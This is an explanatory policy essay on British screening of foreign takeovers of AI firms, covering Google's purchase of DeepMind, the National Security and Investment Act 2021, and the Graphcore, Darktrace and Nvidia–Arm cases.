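# Should governments block foreign takeovers of domestic AI firms?

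## Google's purchase of DeepMind and the argument that Britain should have stopped it

Many governments now review foreign purchases of artificial intelligence (AI) companies, and some can prohibit them. Whether they should do so to keep AI firms in domestic hands is disputed. In the United Kingdom, the dispute goes back to Google's 2014 purchase of DeepMind, a London laboratory that later became one of the world's leading AI laboratories. The government at the time let the sale pass without comment, which some British investors and politicians have since regretted. Since January 2022, the National Security and Investment Act 2021 has allowed ministers to examine such purchases and prohibit them on national security grounds.

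A takeover is the purchase of enough of a company's shares to control it. The company's patents, code, data and employment contracts come with it, though staff can still resign. The buyer also gains the right to decide who runs the company, what it works on and where its managers are based, and can wait years before using that right.

Officials can block a takeover through merger control or investment screening. In merger control, a competition authority assesses whether the purchase would harm competition, regardless of the buyer's nationality. In investment screening, a government reviews purchases and stakes, usually on national security grounds, and can set conditions or prohibit the deal. A deal can pass one review and fail the other. For instance, a young laboratory with no sales has no market share for a competition authority to weigh, even though a government might want to keep it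 in domestic hands.

People who want governments to screen takeovers of AI firms usually appeal to national capability, meaning what a country can develop, run or rely on in AI. The phrase covers three aims. The first is to keep decisions and skilled jobs in the country. The second is to ensure that its government, companies and researchers can keep using the technology whatever a foreign government or supplier decides. The third is to keep the technology away from rivals. The third aim hardly arises when the buyer comes from an allied country, as Google did, so the argument over DeepMind has been about the first two.

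### The sale in 2014

In January 2014, DeepMind was four years old, with a one-page website, no revenue and one striking research result, a program that learned to play Atari video games. It became famous later, for AlphaGo, which beat a world champion at the board game Go in 2016, and AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins. Yet The Spectator's *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics* describes a bidding war for the company between Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, and Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, all of whom ran American companies. If ministers had turned Google away and done nothing else, DeepMind could still have gone to another American owner.

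Google confirmed the purchase on 27 January but not the price. *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014) collected press estimates ranging from $400 million to $500 million. The Guardian's *Google acquires UK artificial intelligence startup Deepmind for £400m* (2014) gave £400 million, the figure most British accounts still use. The Spectator's figure is $650 million, roughly £400 million at the exchange rate of the time.

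Google let Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, keep the headquarters in London and, according to The Spectator, pursue more or less whatever he liked. This was an understanding between a buyer and a founder rather than an undertaking, which is a promise a buyer makes about matters such as jobs or headquarters, sometimes to a government and in binding form. Pfizer, the American drug company, offered Downing Street such commitments the year Google bought DeepMind, when it tried to buy its British rival AstraZeneca.

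Nobody in government seems to have thought DeepMind was a comparable case. The AI Now Institute, an American research group, found no formal government statement on the sale and only one mention of DeepMind that year in Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. That mention came in a House of Lords debate on research spending in July, months after the deal had closed. Ministers had narrow powers to intervene in any case, and AI was not yet a separate subject of industrial policy. The institute says the government treated it as one part of the "digital economy".

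### Hogarth's argument

Four years later, in June 2018, the British investor Ian Hogarth argued in his essay *AI Nationalism* that Britain had made a mistake. Most of the essay is a forecast of how governments would behave once they understood what machine learning, the technique of training programs on data, could do.

Hogarth starts with three ways progress in AI could unsettle relations between states. Commercial uses would create vast businesses and destroy millions of jobs, and the country that invested most effectively might become the richest. The country that invested earliest in military uses, from cyber attack to autonomous weapons, might gain military supremacy. More general AI would also speed up science, which Hogarth thinks may be the most profound source of instability. His example is a state whose lead in AI allows it to build the first workable fusion reactor.

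He argues that no government could ignore these stakes, but that the expertise sat in seven companies, all American or Chinese. Other countries would struggle to tax those companies and would come to depend on them, which he compares to a new kind of colonialism. Matt Clifford took up the idea in his newsletter, *Matt's Thoughts In Between*, the week the essay appeared. He used the term "AI client states" for countries that must align themselves with an AI superpower because they have no strategic capability of their own.

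Hogarth saw an opportunity for smaller countries. He guessed that perhaps 700 people in the world could contribute to the most advanced AI research, and Britain had an unusually large number of them. The leading companies were then spending hundreds of millions of dollars on computing, an amount that a government of Britain's size could afford.

Hogarth lists nine actions such a government might take, roughly in order of how often governments had taken them over the previous decade. The more common ones are funding research, shaping standards, subsidising venture capital, investing directly in companies and becoming their customer. The rarer ones are blocking foreign acquisitions, foreign investment and partnerships with foreign companies, and the rarest is nationalisation. He expected governments to take the rarer actions much more often. In particular, he predicted that political leaders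 would start to ask whether they should block, or even reverse, purchases of important AI start-ups.

DeepMind was his chief example. He asked whether, with hindsight, it would have been better for the government to block the sale, and whether there was still a case for buying DeepMind out of Google and making it independent again. He didn't answer either question directly, but he found it "hard to believe" that Britain would not be better off with an independent DeepMind. He also doubted that either main party was ready to think about it. Conservative MPs responded by citing British Leyland, the carmaker whose state rescue became a byword for failed intervention, and he thought Labour's leaders were more interested in nationalising railways. Clifford disagreed mildly, and only on this last point, because he had heard that people around the Labour leadership were open to radical ideas about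 technology.

Hogarth also gives much of the case against his own suggestion. He calls Google an excellent parent company that paid for computing power and staff, and its spending on DeepMind was reported at $160 million in 2016 alone. To follow the same plan independently, DeepMind would have needed to raise close to half a billion dollars between 2014 and 2018. That looked feasible in the investment boom of 2018, but he thought it "a tall order" in 2014 for a company with no revenue. He concluded that selling was probably the founders' most ambitious option.

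Hogarth also does not fully approve of the nationalism he predicts. He calls it "a dangerous path" and would like AI to end up as a global public good under an international non-profit body. In the meantime, he writes, Britain needs to invest in and protect its AI companies so that it has some weight when countries negotiate. But in the long run he wanted DeepMind to be an international non-profit rather than a national champion. The company was not wholly British-owned even before Google bought it. Hogarth notes that its first investors came from Silicon Valley and Hong Kong.

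About six years after the essay appeared, the AI Now Institute called it prescient but regretted its influence. The institute argued that talk of an AI arms race had misdirected British policy, with ministers aiming to rank third in the world and measuring success by frontier research, without a clear idea of what a domestic AI industry was for. This matters for takeovers because a government that cannot say which aim it is pursuing cannot tell which sales would damage that aim.

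### What a prohibition would have changed

A ban on the sale would have kept out Google's money as well as its control. Hogarth's half a billion dollars covers only the first four years, and later costs were far larger. DeepMind's British regulatory filings show that it used more than $9.6 billion of Google's capital for operating expenses in the five years to 2024. By comparison, the sovereign AI investment programme that British ministers were describing in June 2026 totalled £1.6 billion. Computing power was at least as scarce as money. DeepMind gave access to it as a reason for selling, according to the AI Now Institute, which also cites a 2023 estimate that Britain had 1.4 percent of the world's computing capacity.

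An independent DeepMind might still have found backers after its first successes. OpenAI and Anthropic, which Google has lately been trying to catch, both started after 2014 and outside any large technology company. But both grew in California and relied on capital and computing power from Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Their history shows that a laboratory could become one of the best without selling itself outright, but it is weaker evidence that one could have done so from London in 2014, or without an American company among its backers.

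Britain could not have counted on keeping DeepMind in London after the sale, but Hassabis ran it from there for more than twelve years. In 2023 Google merged it with Google Brain, its American AI laboratory, and put him in charge of the combined group. A Bloomberg column, published by ThePrint as *London's DeepMind loss leaves a very bitter taste* (2026), sums up the result: "Externally, DeepMind was a US takeover. Internally, it became a British one." Much of Britain's standing in AI research rested on this one foreign-owned laboratory. The AI Now Institute quotes a 2023 calculation that Britain's share of citations in the top 100 recent AI papers was 7.2 percent with DeepMind and 1.9 percent without it. In March 2026, in the debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Technology Sovereignty* (2026), a minister still counted the King's Cross teams working on Gemini, Google's main family of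 AI models, among the country's "huge strengths".

On 5 August 2026 Google made Hassabis chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Hassabis and Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and Alphabet, announced the change in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Koray Kavukcuoglu, a colleague from DeepMind's early years, took over day-to-day management as senior vice-president in charge of Gemini and frontier research, reporting to Pichai. Hassabis said he would go on working from London. According to the Bloomberg column, Kavukcuoglu works in Mountain View, California, which the announcement did not mention, and Google is abolishing the post of divisional chief executive.

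The move of DeepMind's leadership is the best evidence for those who would have blocked the sale. Google had owned the right to make that move since 2014, and no one in Britain had a say when it did. A binding undertaking might have delayed the move, but such promises are usually "time-limited or fudgeable", according to the column, and few would have lasted twelve years.

It is less clear how much Britain lost in August. The top executive job moved, and other senior posts often follow, but neither Google nor the column reported any transfer of research teams out of London. Moving the job out of London does not seem to have been the motive. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) placed the change in the context of Google's struggle to keep pace with OpenAI and Anthropic, and Nolan (2026) gave the causes in the title of *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and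 staff burnout led to the unraveling*. An independent company in the same trouble might also have changed its chief executive, but its board could have looked for a successor who would work in London.

The column also estimates DeepMind's present value. Alphabet was worth about $400 billion when it bought DeepMind and is now worth about $4.4 trillion. If DeepMind accounts for 1 percent of that total, it would be worth $44 billion, or some £33 billion at the column's exchange rate. That is about 80 times the £400 million Google paid, and would put DeepMind in the top quarter of the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed companies.

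The 1 percent is a guess, as the column acknowledges. DeepMind's shares have no market price, its revenue comes from other parts of Alphabet, and since its merger with Google Brain there is no separate DeepMind to value. The estimate is also proportional to the assumed percentage. A share of 0.1 percent gives $4.4 billion, and 5 percent gives $220 billion. Even the right percentage would measure what DeepMind is worth inside Google, with Google's data centres and billions of users, which may be very different from what it would have been worth alone. Much of any gain would also have gone to the investors from Silicon Valley and Hong Kong. The column calls for a home market in which growing companies can raise enough capital that they have less reason to sell, but it does not conclude that Britain should have blocked the sale.

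### The American restrictions of June 2026

Two months before the change at DeepMind, events in Washington had already shifted the British debate from where AI firms are located to who can use their models. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered the American company Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the order as covering foreign nationals both inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company saw no way to comply except to switch both models off for every customer.

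The order cited national security without giving details. Anthropic understood the concern to be a "jailbreak", a way to get round the safeguards that stop a model from helping with tasks such as cyber attacks. It thought the evidence for this was weak. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official instead blamed how the company reacted when the government raised its concerns.

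The restrictions lasted 18 days. The Commerce Department lifted them on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Customers began to regain access the next day.

On 7 July the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published *Science diplomacy* (2026), a report on how Britain should use its scientific strength abroad. The report cited the Anthropic order and later limits on OpenAI's newest models as evidence that Britain "may not be able to count on its allies", a line that eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence* quotes. Two days later the committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, told the Commons that the order had proved "that there is actually a kill switch". Her speech is in Beyond the Vote's *Science, innovation and technology Committee* (2026).

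The committee doubted that the government's doctrine of leverage would be enough. A minister had told the House of Lords on 16 June that Britain need not control AI models if it supplies parts of the industry, such as specialised chips, that other countries cannot do without, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The committee wanted ministers to define what they meant by technological sovereignty, identify the dependencies that mattered and direct investment and procurement accordingly. Ministers had declined to publish a list of technologies in need of British investment. Keir Starmer, then the outgoing prime minister, said that publishing one would mean "telegraphing our specific vulnerabilities to hostile actors", according to Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* (2026).

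The episode supports the committee in part, because it shows that a foreign government can remove a leading model overnight. It is weak evidence that Washington would single Britain out, since American customers lost the models too, as one peer pointed out in the Lords. The limits on OpenAI's models are more troubling in that respect. Computer Weekly's *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition* reports that they confined access to a small group of American companies and organisations that the Trump administration had approved. Close relations with the developers did not protect British users, who lost both Anthropic models even though Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had examined them before their release.

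The terms of the June order also suggest that DeepMind's ownership matters even while its researchers stay in London. The same order, addressed to Google, would bar British staff at King's Cross from the models they had helped to build. Skilled jobs at home therefore do not guarantee access. An independent British laboratory would have been better placed in this respect, though it would still have depended on Washington for any American chips or data centres it used.

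None of this shows that blocking a sale produces such a laboratory. Onwurah told the Commons that DeepMind's failure to remain UK-owned was one of the things Britain should most regret, but she went on to recommend specialist investment funds, international talent and government contracts for young British firms, not more prohibitions. A prohibition in 2014 would have stopped Google from buying DeepMind's shares, but Google could still have offered jobs to DeepMind's researchers one by one. For a blocked sale to create a lasting British capability, someone would have had to provide the half a billion dollars DeepMind needed by 2018, and the billions it needed later, even though the company had nothing yet to sell.

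## What British law now allows, from the 2018 Lords report to the 2021 Act

Two months before Hogarth's essay appeared, the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence had already taken evidence on why British AI companies sold themselves so early, which it reported in *AI in the UK* (2018). The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, cited the recent sales of DeepMind to Google, VocalIQ to Apple, SwiftKey to Microsoft and Magic Pony to Twitter. It saw these sales as proof that British start-ups were succeeding, but was uneasy that the buyers were foreign. It thought British investors encouraged founders to sell companies "before they have reached their full potential". The committee put DeepMind's price at up to £650 million, but it seems to have used the wrong currency sign, since other accounts give $650 million.

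Witnesses disagreed about whether money was the problem. Eileen Burbidge, an investor who chaired the industry body Tech City UK, said Britain had no shortage of capital at any stage of a company's life. Libby Kinsey, co-founder of Project Juno, said European investors had smaller funds than American ones and less appetite for risk. David Barber of University College London said many British start-ups had succeeded only after going to Silicon Valley for investment. The committee's view was closer to Kinsey's and Barber's. It found that people were willing to back new companies in Britain, but the money to expand them was harder to find.

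It therefore recommended that the government reserve part of a new £2.5 billion fund at the state-owned British Business Bank for small and medium-sized AI companies seeking to grow. It also asked for more visas for skilled workers and standard terms for companies spun out of universities. The measures in its summary did not include a power to block sales, and the committee observed that the industry had flourished largely without government attempts to direct it. The government replied in June 2018. That month it launched the £2.5 billion fund as British Patient Capital, to invest in growing companies across the economy.

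The Lords debated the report on 19 November 2018 (Hansard, 2018). Lord Hollick, who had sat on the committee, called for the competition authority to watch sales of this kind. Under the law at the time, however, the authority could have done little about DeepMind's sale even if it had been watching.

### Why the earlier law missed companies without revenue

Before 2022, ministers intervened in takeovers mainly under the merger rules in the Enterprise Act 2002. They could step in on a few public interest grounds, including national security, but normally only if the deal was big enough for the competition authority to review. A deal qualified if the company being bought had annual UK turnover of more than £70 million, or if the merger created or enlarged a share of at least 25 percent in the supply of some product or service in the UK.

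DeepMind had no turnover in 2014, and the share-of-supply test probably would not have caught it either. The authority has wide discretion over what counts as a product or service, but DeepMind was not yet supplying one to anybody, so buying it could not increase Google's share. A separate power covered defence contractors of any size that held government secrets, but DeepMind was not one.

In June 2018 ministers cut the turnover threshold to £1 million for a few sensitive technologies and let a deal in those fields qualify if the company for sale alone had a 25 percent share of supply. They added AI to the list in July 2020. A laboratory with no sales would still usually have escaped review, because both tests measured a company's present business and its value lies in its staff and research.

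### How the 2021 Act works

The National Security and Investment Act 2021 (NSI Act) dropped both tests and instead uses how much control the buyer gains. The mandatory rules apply when a buyer's shares or votes rise above 25 percent, above 50 percent, or to 75 percent or more. They also apply when the buyer gains the right to pass or block any class of company resolution, as the law firm Paul Weiss explains in its briefing *UK Government Confirms Changes to NSIA Mandatory Notification Sectors* (2026). The target company need not be British but must carry on activities in the UK, and Ashurst's *Quickguide UK National Security and Investment Control Regime* notes that there is no minimum amount of activity.

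If the company works in one of 17 sensitive areas, including AI, the buyer must notify the government and obtain clearance before completing the purchase. Once officials accept the notification as complete, the government has 30 working days to clear the deal or call it in. To call it in, the government needs only a reasonable suspicion that the deal may create a risk to national security. The call-in starts a detailed assessment of up to 30 working days, which ministers can extend by 45, or by longer if the buyer agrees.

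A final order requires stronger grounds. The minister must be satisfied, on the balance of probabilities, that the risk exists, and must reasonably consider the conditions or prohibition necessary and proportionate. In the year to March 2026, the government took an average of 69 working days from call-in to final order, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026).

If a buyer completes a notifiable purchase without clearance, the deal is void and has no legal effect. The buyer also risks a fine of up to £10 million or 5 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and individuals can go to prison for up to five years. The government has been lenient so far. According to Baker McKenzie, officials identified 42 potential offences in 2025-26 but imposed no penalties, accepting assurances that the companies would comply in future. Parties can also ask the government to validate a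 void deal retrospectively.

Ministers can call in deals that nobody had to notify. Katten's *National Security Meets Investment* explains that these include purchases of assets and stakes that give the buyer "material influence" over a company's policy. Ministers must call in such a deal within six months of learning of it and within five years of its completion. The first deal they prohibited, in July 2022, was a licence rather than a takeover, and would have let a Chinese company use vision-sensing technology from the University of Manchester.

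Ministers can also undo a finished sale, as Hogarth predicted governments would want to. In December 2021, weeks before the Act came into force, a British company with Chinese state-affiliated backers bought 80.2 percent of FTDI, a British semiconductor business. Ministers called the deal in two years later and then ordered the buyer to sell. The buyer challenged the order in the High Court and lost. BCLP's *UK Investment Screening* (2026) reports that the case ended on 1 July 2026, when a new owner received approval with conditions. Ministers could not do the same to Google, because the Act exempts purchases completed before 12 November 2020, according to the UK government's *National Security and Investment Act guidance on acquisitions*.

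Ministers can use all these powers only where there is a risk to national security. The Act does not define national security, which leaves them considerable room, but they cannot block a sale merely because Britain would lose jobs, a headquarters or future profits. Keeping technology from a hostile state easily qualifies as a security reason. Assured access qualifies when the armed forces, the emergency services or critical infrastructure depend on what the company supplies. The wish to keep decisions and skilled jobs in the country, which underlies much of the regret about DeepMind, does not qualify without another security reason.

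The Act also applies to buyers of any nationality, including British ones, so it is not strictly a law against foreign takeovers. A British buyer with worrying backers or plans has to pass the same test.

### What counts as an AI company

The sector rules are in *The National Security and Investment Act 2021 (Notifiable Acquisition)* (2021). They define AI as technology for programming or training a device or software to pursue a specific objective by perceiving environments through data, interpreting the data with automated processing "designed to approximate cognitive abilities", and making recommendations, predictions or decisions.

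That definition would cover many companies, but the 2021 regulations narrow it by purpose. A company is covered only if it researches AI, or develops or produces things that use it, for one of three purposes: identifying or tracking objects, people or events; advanced robotics; or cyber security. A company working on AI for translation or drug discovery may therefore fall outside the AI category, even if its work is advanced.

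On 12 March 2026 the government announced changes after a consultation that began in July 2025. Its first draft excluded companies that use off-the-shelf AI as an internal tool. It also added the development of AI systems where the work creates or improves AI capabilities, speeds up computation, or produces technology that consumers cannot get. Some respondents complained that this would still catch routine business. In its reply, *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* (2026), the government promised to cover only companies that create or modify AI systems themselves. It would exclude the use of licensed third-party systems, along with certain modifications and tests that businesses make when putting a system to ordinary use. The reply did not include the revised wording, and the government was still considering which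 kinds of testing are relevant to national security.

Clifford Chance welcomes the change in *Reforms to the UK's National Security and Investment screening regime*, saying it will free most end-users of AI from notification. Ministers said they would lay the amending regulations before Parliament later in 2026, and in July they still planned to do so. On 28 September the changes still needed secondary legislation, according to *Under Burnham, Investment Screening Remains Hard to Predict*, a commentary by Dan Spacie for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank. Until new regulations come into force, the 2021 wording applies.

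### DeepMind's sale under the two definitions

If a company like the DeepMind of January 2014 came up for sale today, Google's purchase of all its shares would pass the ownership threshold. The company's lack of revenue would not matter, and its work would plainly count as AI research. It is less clear whether that research had a purpose on the 2021 list. DeepMind's one-page website gave simulations, e-commerce and games as its first commercial uses, and none of these is on the list. A lawyer could argue that its Atari program, which learned from the images on the screen, had to identify and track objects such as a ball or an enemy ship. But any such tracking served to win a game, and the research was about learning in general.

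Under the 2021 definition, it is doubtful whether Google would have to notify the government. Its lawyers would probably do so anyway, because the £400 million purchase would be void if notification turned out to be mandatory and they hadn't given it. The rules also allow voluntary notification, and ministers could call in the deal even if no one notified them.

The proposed definition largely removes the doubt about notification, because DeepMind created AI systems and its results improved what such systems could do. Notification remains uncertain only because the final wording is not yet available. The reform therefore narrows the rules for a retailer that licenses a chatbot, but appears to widen them for a general-purpose laboratory.

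Some versions of the deal would escape mandatory notification under either definition. Google could buy a 20 percent stake with no special voting rights. It could also buy DeepMind's code and hire its researchers without buying any shares. Microsoft did something similar in 2024, when it licensed the models of Inflection, an American AI start-up, and hired most of its staff. Ministers could call in a purchase of code, or a stake that brought material influence, but the Act does not let them stop a researcher from changing employer.

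Notification would only have started a review. To block the sale, a minister would have had to show that American ownership of a four-year-old laboratory working on game-playing AI put national security at risk. It is hard to see what evidence a minister could have offered in 2014. A minister today could cite the American restrictions of June 2026, and might use them to argue for conditions on access.

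### How often ministers intervene

The government received 1,324 notifications between April 2025 and March 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Investment screening powers protect national security and support growth* (2026). It reviewed 1,220 in that time, cleared 95.6 percent and called in the other 4.4 percent, or 54 deals. It also called in six deals that officials found by monitoring the market, for a total of 60. Ministers made nine final orders. Eight imposed conditions, and one blocked a deal that would have passed graphene-related technology from Versarien, a British company, to a venture with a Chinese partner.

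AI accounted for little of this work. According to Baker McKenzie's reading of the official report, about 7 percent of call-ins, or roughly four deals, concerned AI companies, down from 21 percent the year before. None of the nine final orders fell under the AI heading. With so few cases, the drop may mean little. A deal can also belong to several sectors, so an AI company that serves the armed forces may also appear under defence. Still, ministers who wanted to keep AI companies in British hands would have intervened in more AI deals than this.

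The figures for the origin of buyers show where their concern lies:

| Buyers linked to | Accepted notifications | Call-ins | Final orders (of nine) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 72% | 52% | 5 |
| United States | 28% | 23% | at least 1 |
| China | 2% | 30% | 3 |

The columns do not add up exactly because one deal can have several buyers and one buyer can have links to several countries. American buyers take part in more than a quarter of notified deals and receive slightly less scrutiny than that share would suggest. Buyers linked to China take part in very few notified deals but are involved in almost a third of call-ins.

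Ministers still rarely prohibit deals. In June 2026 they stopped a Chinese telecommunications company from buying TTG, which supplies communications to British emergency services and government bodies. According to BCLP, that was the eighth prohibition since January 2022. The count excludes any buyers who gave up before ministers reached a decision, so it understates the Act's effect by an unknown amount.

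### Graphcore and Darktrace

In 2018 Hogarth listed Graphcore and Darktrace among the British AI companies that were still independent. Foreign buyers acquired both in 2024, when the NSI Act was in force, and ministers allowed both sales.

Graphcore, a Bristol company, designed AI processors and hoped to compete with Nvidia, the American company that dominates that market. Investors valued it at about $2.8 billion in 2020, but it struggled to win large customers. SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, bought it in July 2024. According to UKTN (2024), newspapers had reported fears that the Act would delay the sale. Graphcore's chief executive, Nigel Toon, told Sifted that the government approved it after a national security review. Toon also said that capital had become harder to raise over the previous two years and that SoftBank would invest in the British team. SiliconANGLE (2024)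 reported plans to expand that team significantly.

Darktrace, a Cambridge company that used AI to detect cyber attacks, was in a much stronger position. Thoma Bravo, an American private equity firm, agreed to buy it in April 2024, and by the time the sale closed its shares were in the FTSE 100. Cyber security is one of the purposes in the 2021 regulations, so there was none of the doubt that surrounds DeepMind. Menon (2024) reported in *Thoma Bravo-Darktrace deal needs antitrust, security clearances in range of countries* that the offer was conditional on British investment approval. Darktrace had met every regulatory condition by 16 September, according to Sharecast News' *Thoma Bravo acquisition of Darktrace clears regulatory hurdles* (2024). Thoma Bravo completed the purchase on 1 October for about $5.3 billion and took the company off the London Stock Exchange (Thoma Bravo, 2024).

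The sales of Graphcore and Darktrace weaken the idea that Britain lost DeepMind only because ministers lacked the power to intervene. By 2024 ministers had that power. They used it to review the purchase of these two companies, among the country's best-known in AI, by buyers from allied countries, and cleared both deals. If they had blocked the Graphcore sale, the company would have had to find money elsewhere, as DeepMind would have ten years earlier. Their decision to clear the Darktrace sale is a better test of whether they value British ownership for its own sake, because Darktrace was a large public company with customers and revenue.

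### Access as a condition of sale

Ministers have done more to protect supply than ownership. RUSI's commentary lists the loss of assured access to important capabilities as one of the recurring concerns in their decisions. In 2025 they allowed the American company Quantum Design to buy Oxford NanoScience, which makes equipment for very low-temperature research, on condition that it keep manufacturing in and supplying from the UK. Spacie finds similar concerns in the 2022 order on Sepura, which makes radios for the emergency services, even though the buyer, Epiris, was British.

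A condition of this kind suits a factory better than an AI laboratory. Officials can check whether a plant is still open and delivering equipment. An AI model needs constant updates and large amounts of computing power, so a promise to supply this year's model may be worth little in two years. American law could also override the promise. If Google had agreed in 2014 to give Britain permanent access to DeepMind's work, the agreement would not have exempted Google from an order like the one Anthropic received in June 2026. A condition could still require a buyer to keep a working copy of a model in the UK, along with the staff and computers to run it, although an American order might limit what the buyer could add to the model.

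It is uncertain whether ministers will ask for more such conditions. Andy Burnham became prime minister on 20 July 2026 and moved the unit that runs the screening system from the Cabinet Office to an enlarged business department. BCLP see no sign so far that the new department will intervene less, though some observers might expect it to give more weight to investment and growth. Burnham's government also inherited two conflicting policies. Under Starmer, ministers grew more worried about dependence on American technology while the Treasury and other departments courted foreign investment, including from China.

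Spacie expects ministers to change their view of which companies are too important to leave uncontrolled as their idea of sovereignty changes. They would not need a new law to act on this, because the Act leaves "national security" undefined and the High Court confirmed in the FTDI case that it gives them wide discretion. If a government came to regard access to advanced AI as a security matter, it could start attaching conditions to sales like Graphcore's. Ministers have not said which AI capabilities Britain must control, so buyers have little guidance.

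## Nvidia's bid for Arm and what it costs to block a sale

The American chip company Nvidia met official resistance when it tried to buy Arm, a chip designer based in Cambridge, whereas Google had met none when it bought DeepMind. The NSI Act was not yet in force when Nvidia made its offer in September 2020, but Arm had enough revenue to fall under the older merger rules. Nvidia abandoned the bid 17 months later. The case shows what a government can keep by resisting a foreign buyer, although Arm was already foreign-owned.

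Arm designs central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose processors that run a device's software, and charges other companies to use the designs rather than making chips itself. The designs are based on Arm's instruction set, the list of basic commands a processor understands. Programmers have to adapt software written for one instruction set before it will run on another, which makes it hard for Arm's customers to leave. Most customers license a finished design, but a few, such as Apple and Qualcomm, license only the instruction set and design their own processors.

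Most of the calculation in AI happens on another kind of chip, the graphics processing unit (GPU), and Nvidia supplied more than 90 percent of those used in data centres. But a GPU also needs a CPU to run the surrounding software and network controllers to move data between machines. A growing share of data-centre CPUs used Arm's designs, as did nearly all of the more advanced network controllers. Nvidia was therefore trying to buy a company whose designs its competitors needed.

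### SoftBank's promises on British jobs

SoftBank, which later bought Graphcore, paid £24.4 billion for Arm in 2016, 43 percent above the previous closing share price, according to Arm (2016). About 95 percent of shareholders' votes backed the sale, according to IT Pro's *ARM shareholders approve SoftBank takeover*, but Lord Myners, a former City minister, complained that Britain was "selling out of our winners".

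To win political support, SoftBank gave undertakings under a new procedure in the Takeover Code, the rules for buying public companies. It promised to at least double Arm's British staff within five years, to employ more people abroad and to keep the headquarters in Cambridge for the same period (Oxford Law Blogs, 2016). The target was 3,498 British employees by autumn 2021. SoftBank also pledged to keep the share of technical staff at 76.7 percent, so that it could not meet the target with low-paid jobs (City AM, *How SoftBank won "national interest" backing from Theresa May*). The Takeover Panel, which enforces the code, could ask a court to make SoftBank comply (Conventus Law, 2016).

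SoftBank kept its promise, and Arm had more than 3,500 British employees in 2021. The undertakings expired that September. In March 2022, Arm announced that it would cut 12 to 15 percent of its jobs worldwide, mostly in Britain and the United States. UKTN's *Arm cuts 40% of UK jobs created by SoftBank’s 2016 pledge* (2022) reports that about 40 percent of the British jobs added under the pledge had gone by October 2022. Losing roughly 700 of those 1,730 jobs would leave Arm with about 1,000 more British staff than in 2016. In a statement quoted in City AM's *Chip designer Arm’s workforce nearly halves despite SoftBank promise*, Arm attributed its lower headcount to a restructuring and the separation of one of its businesses.

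### The Save Arm campaign

Nvidia offered $40 billion for Arm, a little over half of it in its own shares. Hermann Hauser, a co-founder of Acorn Computers, which designed the first Arm processor, responded with an open letter to Prime Minister Boris Johnson and a campaign called Save Arm.

Hauser made three arguments against the sale. He expected Nvidia to move jobs out of Cambridge and Arm's other British sites. He also thought the deal would destroy Arm's position as the "Switzerland" of the chip industry, a neutral supplier to hundreds of companies, many of which competed with Nvidia. Finally, he warned that an American owner would bring Arm under American export rules, letting Washington decide who could buy British designs.

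He wanted the government to approve the sale only with binding guarantees on jobs, equal treatment of customers and an exemption from American restrictions. Nvidia could offer the first two but had no power to grant the exemption. He preferred a London listing with state support.

### Why regulators objected

In April 2021 the culture secretary, Oliver Dowden, issued a notice that allowed ministers to consider national security alongside competition. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reported to him in July, and its *NVIDIA* (2021) summarises the report.

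The CMA concluded that Nvidia would be able to harm its rivals through Arm and would profit from doing so. Nvidia could refuse to license new designs to a competitor, charge more for them or supply a worse version. It could also make its GPUs work better with its own Arm-based processors than with anyone else's. Arm would lose some licence fees, but Nvidia would probably gain more from extra chip sales. The CMA found a realistic prospect of substantial harm to competition in data centres, cars, games consoles and connected devices.

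Nvidia offered to keep licensing Arm's designs to everyone on equal terms. The CMA rejected the offer because it doubted that anyone could define equal treatment precisely enough, or check it, in such a technical, fast-changing business. A customer might not know if an engineer had given Nvidia's request priority, whereas anyone could count the jobs SoftBank had promised.

Ministers then considered security. DCMS's *Proposed acquisition of Arm Ltd by NVIDIA Corporation* (2021), the letter that sent the deal to a full investigation in November, listed five risks. Three followed from weaker competition, which might, for example, reduce the incentive to make products secure. Another was that foreign regulatory processes could change how Arm's subsidiaries were governed. The last was that Britain might lose some of its autonomy to develop and run defence systems that used Arm's technology. The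 final two come close to Hauser's argument about American control. The list did not include jobs in Cambridge, which the law did not allow the minister to consider.

Nvidia and Arm argued in their December reply, *Anticipated acquisition by NVIDIA Corporation of Arm Limited* (2021), that rivals had alternatives, including Intel's designs and RISC-V, a free instruction set. They also disputed that an independent Arm would flourish. SoftBank intended to sell in any case, and had twice considered and rejected a stock market listing. They said shareholders in a listed Arm would demand quick profits and force it to neglect data centres, where Intel was far stronger. Nvidia promised to expand Arm's British engineering teams if the sale went through.

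### The collapse and the New York listing

On 2 December 2021 the Federal Trade Commission, an American competition authority, sued to stop the deal on grounds similar to the CMA's. The companies were also struggling to win approval in the European Union and China, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *Arm to lay off up to 960 staff*. Nvidia withdrew on 8 February 2022, almost three months before the CMA's deadline, and no regulator issued a final prohibition.

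Competition concerns did more to end the deal than Nvidia's nationality did. British and American authorities both objected on competition grounds, and the British minister was legally bound to accept the CMA's findings on competition. Those objections would have had little force against a buyer that did not sell chips, and SoftBank had not faced them when it bought Arm in 2016. Security concerns added to the pressure, but it is impossible to say whether the British government would have stopped the sale on security grounds alone.

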